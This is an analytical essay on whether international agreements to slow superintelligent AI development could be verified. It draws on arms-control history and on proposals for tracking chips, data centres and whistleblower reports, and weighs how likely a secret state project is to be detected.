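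How many missiles would matter depends on the other side's forces. In 2010 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, assured the Senate that Russia could not cheat on New START to a militarily significant degree, partly because of the inspections and partly because American forces would survive an attack anyway. With enough submarines at sea, a few hundred extra Russian warheads would not have changed the outcome of a war. If a single hidden ASI project could produce a decisive advantage, one violation would be enough to matter, and the margin that made missile treaties look safe would not exist.

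The standard also lets small violations pass. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had missiles of a type banned by the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had supplied them and never mentioned it. The United States protested, but there were too few missiles to matter and the treaty survived. In 1992 the secretary of state, James Baker, added that verification should also catch patterns of marginal violations, which pose no immediate danger but may show what a government intends.

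### Violations that detection did not correct

Discovery has sometimes led a cheater to back down. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the Soviet border, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited it. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking satellites. In 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted further agreements, and the radar was an obstacle to them.

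The INF Treaty, by contrast, ended after a dispute over cheating. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It flew the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some purposes, and then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together, these reported tests would have helped Russia develop a missile the treaty banned. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to detect this. It raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and said the United States had violated the treaty, partly by placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. Russia had begun to deploy the 9M729 by early 2017. In February 2019 the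 United States announced that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile.

Detection worked reasonably well here, since the United States made its accusation years before Russia deployed the missile. For several years the response was mostly diplomatic, which was close to what Iklé had feared in 1961. In 2017 the vice chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that the missile gave Russia no advantage in Europe, given where Russia had put it. By the usual standard the violation was not yet militarily significant, which made it easy to put off a stronger response.

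Russia may not have minded losing the treaty. Putin had complained as early as 2007 that it bound Russia while other countries near its borders built the same missiles. American officials had a similar complaint about China, which had never signed and had many such missiles. Both governments seem to have come to value restraint less than they had in 1987, and better inspection would not have changed that. If a government considers an outcome where both sides build missiles (P) as good as one where both hold back (R), only certain detection can deter it from cheating. If it considers P better, no detector is good enough.

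The nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had similar trouble. Before 1991 they missed Iraq's secret programme. They did better in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the country had not told the truth about its plutonium. The discovery led to UN action and to a 1994 deal with the United States that froze the known programme, but North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) argues that the North Korean case was a success of a kind, because neither the treaty nor the agency has any power to enforce compliance, and their job is to expose violations so that others can act. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it would not reassure a state whose safety depended on the others acting.

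### Does one state's cheating encourage others?

Single cases can't show whether states in general respond to what they learn about each other. The best statistical test is by the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow, first in a working paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2014), and then in *Compliance*, a chapter of his 2022 book *Signing Away the Bomb*. He argues that each member of the NPT is willing to comply only so long as others do, and that states judge the others by the treaty's recent record. This is a trust dilemma with many players. There is some direct evidence for his argument. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments when they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that answered said they would do so only if their neighbours did, though they could say this without giving anything up.

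The working paper's data cover every NPT member from 1968 to 2010 except the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. There are up to 5,662 observations, each for one country in one year. The outcome is whether the country had a nuclear weapons programme that year, and the main explanatory variable is the change over three years in the number of members with such programmes. Kaplow uses a logit model, which estimates how each variable multiplies the odds of the outcome. He controls for variables including wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed allies and whether a rival was seeking the bomb.

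His coefficients on the three-year trend are between 0.64 and 0.74 in the models without an interaction, so each additional violator is associated with roughly double the odds that a given member has a programme. Most countries are so unlikely to have one that doubling the odds makes little difference. For the minority with a serious interest in the bomb, a shift from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one is associated with an increase of about 25 percentage points in the probability of having a programme.

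Verification seems to matter in two ways. Members were less likely to seek weapons when more countries had accepted full inspections. The record of violations had a clear effect only when at least a quarter of members had accepted such inspections, as one would expect if a clean record is informative only when inspectors would have caught a cheater. Strong inspections thus make a good record more reassuring and a bad one more alarming, so a government that discovers a violation may have a reason to keep it quiet.

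The result is tentative, partly because it depends on a few cases, as only nine countries had a weapons programme while they were members. Kaplow's trend measure also appears to count the state whose behaviour it is meant to predict, so a state that starts a programme would raise its own trend by one. One of his checks avoids this problem, perhaps by luck. To rule out the possibility that states were simply reacting to a threatening neighbour, he counted only violations outside each state's own region, which also excludes the state itself, and the effect remained significant.

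Secrecy is another problem, because historians dated these programmes with hindsight and governments at the time may not have known about them. Kaplow found the same pattern when he assumed that poorer states, or states without a nuclear-armed ally, learned of a programme only after five years. The hardest objection to answer is that some causes affect many countries at once. In the early 1990s the record improved and several states gave up their programmes, which fits his theory, but the end of the Cold War could explain both. Inspections raise the same problem, because they expanded over decades in which much else changed.

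His account of Japan includes the reasoning of officials. In the early 1970s, when the treaty's prospects were uncertain, secret Japanese commissions studied nuclear options, and officials warned Washington that further tests by India or others might push Japan to seek its own deterrent. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976. A defence study in 1994 and 1995 again advised against nuclear weapons, and listed damage to the non-proliferation regime among the disadvantages. But the American promise to defend Japan was at least as important to the decision, so the record of other states was one of several considerations.

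### Which agreements get signed

All of this evidence comes from agreements that governments chose to sign. States are unlikely to join institutions that require things they have no intention of doing, according to the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. Most members of the NPT never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of whether the treaty would hold back a state that did.

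Governments also tend to limit what they can already see. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963, they could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from a distance. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would accept three. The treaty banned all but underground tests, and the superpowers moved their testing underground. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both sides then put more warheads on their missiles. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments also avoid agreements where inspection would expose too much.

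Verified treaties therefore have a good record partly because they cover the easy cases. Their record shows that inspection can sustain restraint when the weapon is visible, only a large number of weapons would matter, and neither side badly wants more. It can't show how often restraint would have survived where negotiators gave up, because those treaties don't exist. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed without any means of checking compliance. One of the three governments that sponsored it went on to run the largest secret biological weapons programme in history.

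The historical record leaves out violations that nobody discovered. It also leaves out governments that considered cheating but decided that inspectors would catch them, because a state that complied has little reason to reveal that it was tempted. Since both numbers are unknown, historians cannot use the record to calculate how often the risk of detection deters cheating.

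## Estimates of what could be detected today, and what governments say

In September 2026 David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was reversing Ronald Reagan's line about Soviet missiles, "trust, but verify". Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be much easier, because an ASI project would need so much energy, construction and staff that a state could hardly hide it. Both claims are partly right. Outsiders can already find a very large AI data centre without its owner's help, but they cannot yet tell with much confidence what its chips are doing.

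### What a verifier could observe

Most verification proposals start from chips because, of the data, algorithms and computing power an AI project needs, only computing power depends on objects that inspectors can count. A United Nations brief (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers cannot do without it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that verifiers have to confirm both that states use their chips as they declare and that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones.

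The supply chain for AI chips is very narrow, which makes detection easier. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors at a few plants could record each new AI chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

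Verifiers would depend on sales records and owners' declarations for chips already in use. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

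A data centre also turns electricity into heat. One with 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Satellites can photograph that equipment without anyone's permission. Electricity records can also show the steady load, but a utility has to hand them over, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, so inspectors would have many sites to check even with a complete list.

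Pictures and power bills show that a data centre exists, but finding out whether it is training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions takes access. In one version of the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a developer declares what it ran, and verifiers rerun parts of that work on a small cluster that both sides trust to check that the results match. Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much computation the chips did in total. If the declared work accounts for only part of that total, the developer has to explain the difference. Separate devices could read the data that chips send each other, and security features inside the chips could keep their own logs. Software could do most of the comparing, so inspectors would not have to see the developer's models or code, which would ease the transparency-security trade-off.

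The accounting has to be precise. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 5% margin of error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer training a model might get 40% of that. At this rate, 5,000 chips would do 10^25 operations in two months, about half of what outsiders think OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are chip features, network devices and sensors. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If fully built, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely.

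### What is ready and what is not

The layers that depend on people need little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research is done. Satellite photography works now, but they class it as a supplement because it is less robust.

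Estimates of how long the rest will take range from no time to five years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot verify rules about computations in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, for running confidential tests. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover even the AI systems that intelligence agencies use.

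The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on similar equipment. Under the plan, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to data centres open to inspection by each other's auditors, then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the plan, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than $10 billion, and would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For a $50 billion data centre, that is $50 million to $500 million. These are advocates' figures for equipment that nobody has yet built at scale. If they are roughly right, Gan's worry that monitoring might cost more than an agreement is worth looks much less serious,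 at least financially.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. The estimate of a five-year wait concerns different rules. Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored buildings and switch off any whose work inspectors could not verify. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power, and Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat complete shutdown as the dependable last resort. Plan A would keep most of the AI industry running, so its inspectors must distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, which requires new devices.

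A slowdown that exempts commercial AI can fairly be called unverifiable for the next year or several years. That is much less fair for a shutdown, which the United States could probably verify now at every large data centre it knew about. The obstacle to a shutdown is that hardly anyone in government wants one.

### The chance of finding a secret project

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements of how a site's size affects detection, along with the time a site of each size would need to exceed the training limits in existing treaty proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, another proposal would ban runs above 10^25, and two would ban runs above 10^27. The times are based on the assumption that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

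| H100s at the site | Could outsiders find it? | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, and hiding it would be difficult | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless the owner is hiding it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Much less likely | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |

Building ASI might take many larger runs and much more research after a limit is broken, so these times don't measure how long others would have to respond. They do show a tradeoff for anyone drafting a treaty. A limit of 10^27 is fairly easy to police, because only an enormous site could break it within a year, but developers might build something dangerous without reaching it. A limit of 10^24 is harder to police, because a site that satellites would probably miss could break it in a month.

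The judgement about 10,000 H100s relies on one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The sample was small, and nobody was trying to hide the sites, but intelligence agencies have better pictures and many other sources. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state were actively concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, others could not rule out its existence, but they do not put a probability on it.

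Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. Plan A forecasts how much AI computing power China could keep back without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal and that both China and the American inspectors are competent. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, and the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents out of the 200 million expected to exist in early 2029.

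Withholding chips is easier than running them undetected. At about one kilowatt each, 1.5 million H100s would draw 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the total would still be far above the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think is difficult to hide. The forecasters' interval does not include the chance that somebody notices the project once it is operating.

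According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters also calculate that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's main example, a cheating follower catches up within 12 months. The difference is mostly that Gan's follower cheats with all the chips it owns. The least monitoring that deters cheating in that example has a 32% chance of finding a project within those 12 months, and would have a 98% chance within ten years. Taking control of the chip stock might therefore deter cheating more than any improvement in detectors.

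The decade is also a forecast, and it assumes that the hidden project's algorithms don't improve too quickly. Plan A would make AI companies publish their research, and a hidden project could read it. The forecasters respond that the agreed increases in capability should come mostly from adding chips, which the hidden project would lack.

In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a secret project, the AI Futures Project estimates the project's chance of both staying undetected and moving fast enough at under 10%, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. That conclusion holds with the payoffs from Gan's main example. A cheater would expect about 1.2 if failure meant a race, or about 2.0 if failure meant losing only what it had spent, compared to 2.5 for complying.

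A deal that slowed America down would benefit China whether or not China cheated, so that benefit can't be a reason to cheat. One reader of the plan objected that China would win by signing and cheating whatever happened, because the deal would slow America down. The objection holds only if cheating and getting caught both had almost no downside. The cheater's expected payoff would then be 2.57, slightly more than it gets from complying.

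The plan's team had differing intuitions about covert projects, and these numbers could easily be wrong. Some evidence exists on how well chip tracking works today, and it is less encouraging. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, or around 45% of the median.

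That is a crude detection rate for a system with no inspectors in China and, for a long time, little enforcement. Under a treaty, auditors would also watch the factories. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, which a treaty would require China to declare. But a secret project would use chips that its government acquired before the treaty took effect, and the detection record before any treaty is the one Epoch AI describes.

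### How long discovery might take

The estimates of delay are much weaker than the estimates of size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether verifiers could find a site, but not how soon. Even a photograph taken in the first week doesn't help until somebody recognises what it shows.

How long a secret project goes undetected depends heavily on insiders. If each person on the project has a 0.2% chance a year of telling somebody abroad, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 63% with 500 people and about 10% with 50.

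The real rate could be far lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed its scale. If it employed 10,000 people on average, that is one such defection in 150,000 person-years, and at that rate a project with 500 staff would stay secret for about 300 years. This single case can't establish a rate, especially since it is famous because it stayed secret for so long. An AI project would also leave traces in power use and chip sales that a vaccine plant does not. Still, Katzke and Futerman's argument that too many people would know depends on some of them talking, and in a closed state that may take a very long time.

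*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) proposes raising the detection rate through secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, interviews with researchers and the people close to them, and financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring. It also proposes that world leaders publicly declare that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. A researcher in China or the United States might doubt that such a declaration would protect them, but it would at least make it harder for a manager to claim that the work was legal.

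### What could make detection harder

Detection by size works only while dangerous AI needs large sites. Distributed training, in which developers train one model on chips in many places, could remove that need. Harack and colleagues assume that it will become nearly as efficient as training in one place. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run so far at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A's forecasters estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, they would want either a cap on production or redesigned chips that cannot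 train AI.

More efficient algorithms are probably the bigger problem. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which is close to some past estimates, a system that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Hiding the training would go from nearly impossible to fairly easy, the full range of the table. A treaty could lower its limit each year to keep up, but each cut would cover more sites, which would be harder to find and have more owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. They expect control of new chips, and of chips already under inspection, to hold up much better.

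This is why Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes dangerous AI cheaper, as well as large training runs. A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people with an idea and a modest number of computers may be enough to break it. Verification would rely mostly on information from people, through methods such as interviews and whistleblowing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods of development could make their treaty less effective.

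AI systems that do AI research raise a different difficulty, because a state could run them in a data centre it has declared for a legal purpose. There would be no new building to photograph and no missing chips, and fewer people would need to know, so whistleblowing would be less likely. Faster progress would also leave less time to respond.

Kokotajlo favours a proposal to reserve computing power for customers, for example by requiring companies to use 80% of it for them and no more than 20% for research and development. Inspectors would then have to tell the two uses apart. Training a large model looks quite different from answering questions, because the chips exchange data in a different pattern. But an AI agent that writes code for an AI laboratory does much the same computation as one that writes code for a bank. To distinguish them, the monitoring software would need some information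 about the content of the work, and companies and governments will resist that more than a power meter.

Other states can respond to known data centres, unlike hidden ones, without starting a race. Under Plan A, the chips in known data centres would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Kokotajlo would also like new data centres to be destroyed if the deal collapses, so that neither country begins the next race with ten or a hundred times the computing power it had before. Both measures address Iklé's 1961 question about what happens after detection. It is unclear whether either government would give its rival the power to halt its AI industry. Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

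### What Washington and Beijing have said

Public contact between the US and Chinese governments on AI grew quickly in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement. After another summit in September, the United States also announced a dialogue, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Sacks made his remark about verification that month.

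The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's article *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

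None of this slows AI development. Bessent's version concerns how armies use AI, and a state could honour it while building ASI as fast as possible. A state that promised to keep AI under human control could do the same if it thought it could control what it built. Inspection cannot correct that kind of overconfidence. The incident channel may matter more in the short run, because one side could mistake an accident for an attack, or for evidence of a secret project, and respond out of fear.

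Some people outside government want to go further. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed "pacing the frontier", first within companies and eventually with China. Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, discusses his proposal in an opinion article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). She argues that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". She would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, and slow down when they appear. This is sensible, but that particular sign would be harder for a rival to check than the size of a building, because it is internal to a company.

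Some Chinese researchers are interested in verification too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues for records that reveal any tampering and for cryptography that can prove to outsiders what a system did without exposing its data. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, compare verification through oversight, through proof and through infrastructure. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for more research and testing before governments settle on any. Neither is a statement of Chinese policy.

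Sacks's remark is some evidence that American officials think China is unlikely to hold back, since advisers talk to presidents and distrust of China is common in Washington. But a negotiator would say the same thing to get more intrusive inspections, and an official who wanted to race regardless would say it to justify racing. If distrust of China is the reason for racing, the incentive is only apparent, and better verification would reduce it. But the incentive is real for an official who would race regardless, and a new monitoring device would only remove one of his justifications.

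China's friendlier statements are no easier to interpret, because a country that is behind gains from an agreement that stops the leader, whether it means to comply or to use the time to catch up. Plan A's forecasters expect China to accept a deal partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is behind also has more reason to cheat than the leader.

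What governments pay for and what they will accept on their own territory are more informative than what they say. Before the INF Treaty, for example, the United States backed away from unlimited inspections. An administration that regretted being unable to verify Chinese restraint could spend a few billion dollars on verification equipment and let inspectors test it first in an American data centre. Shih and colleagues suggest that the two countries develop such technology in a way that both can trust. Joining that effort would prove little about either side's intentions, because neither would have to stop anything and a state that planned to cheat might join to learn what the devices miss. But the work would shorten the one to five years before anyone can verify a slowdown, and Washington could start its part without China's agreement.
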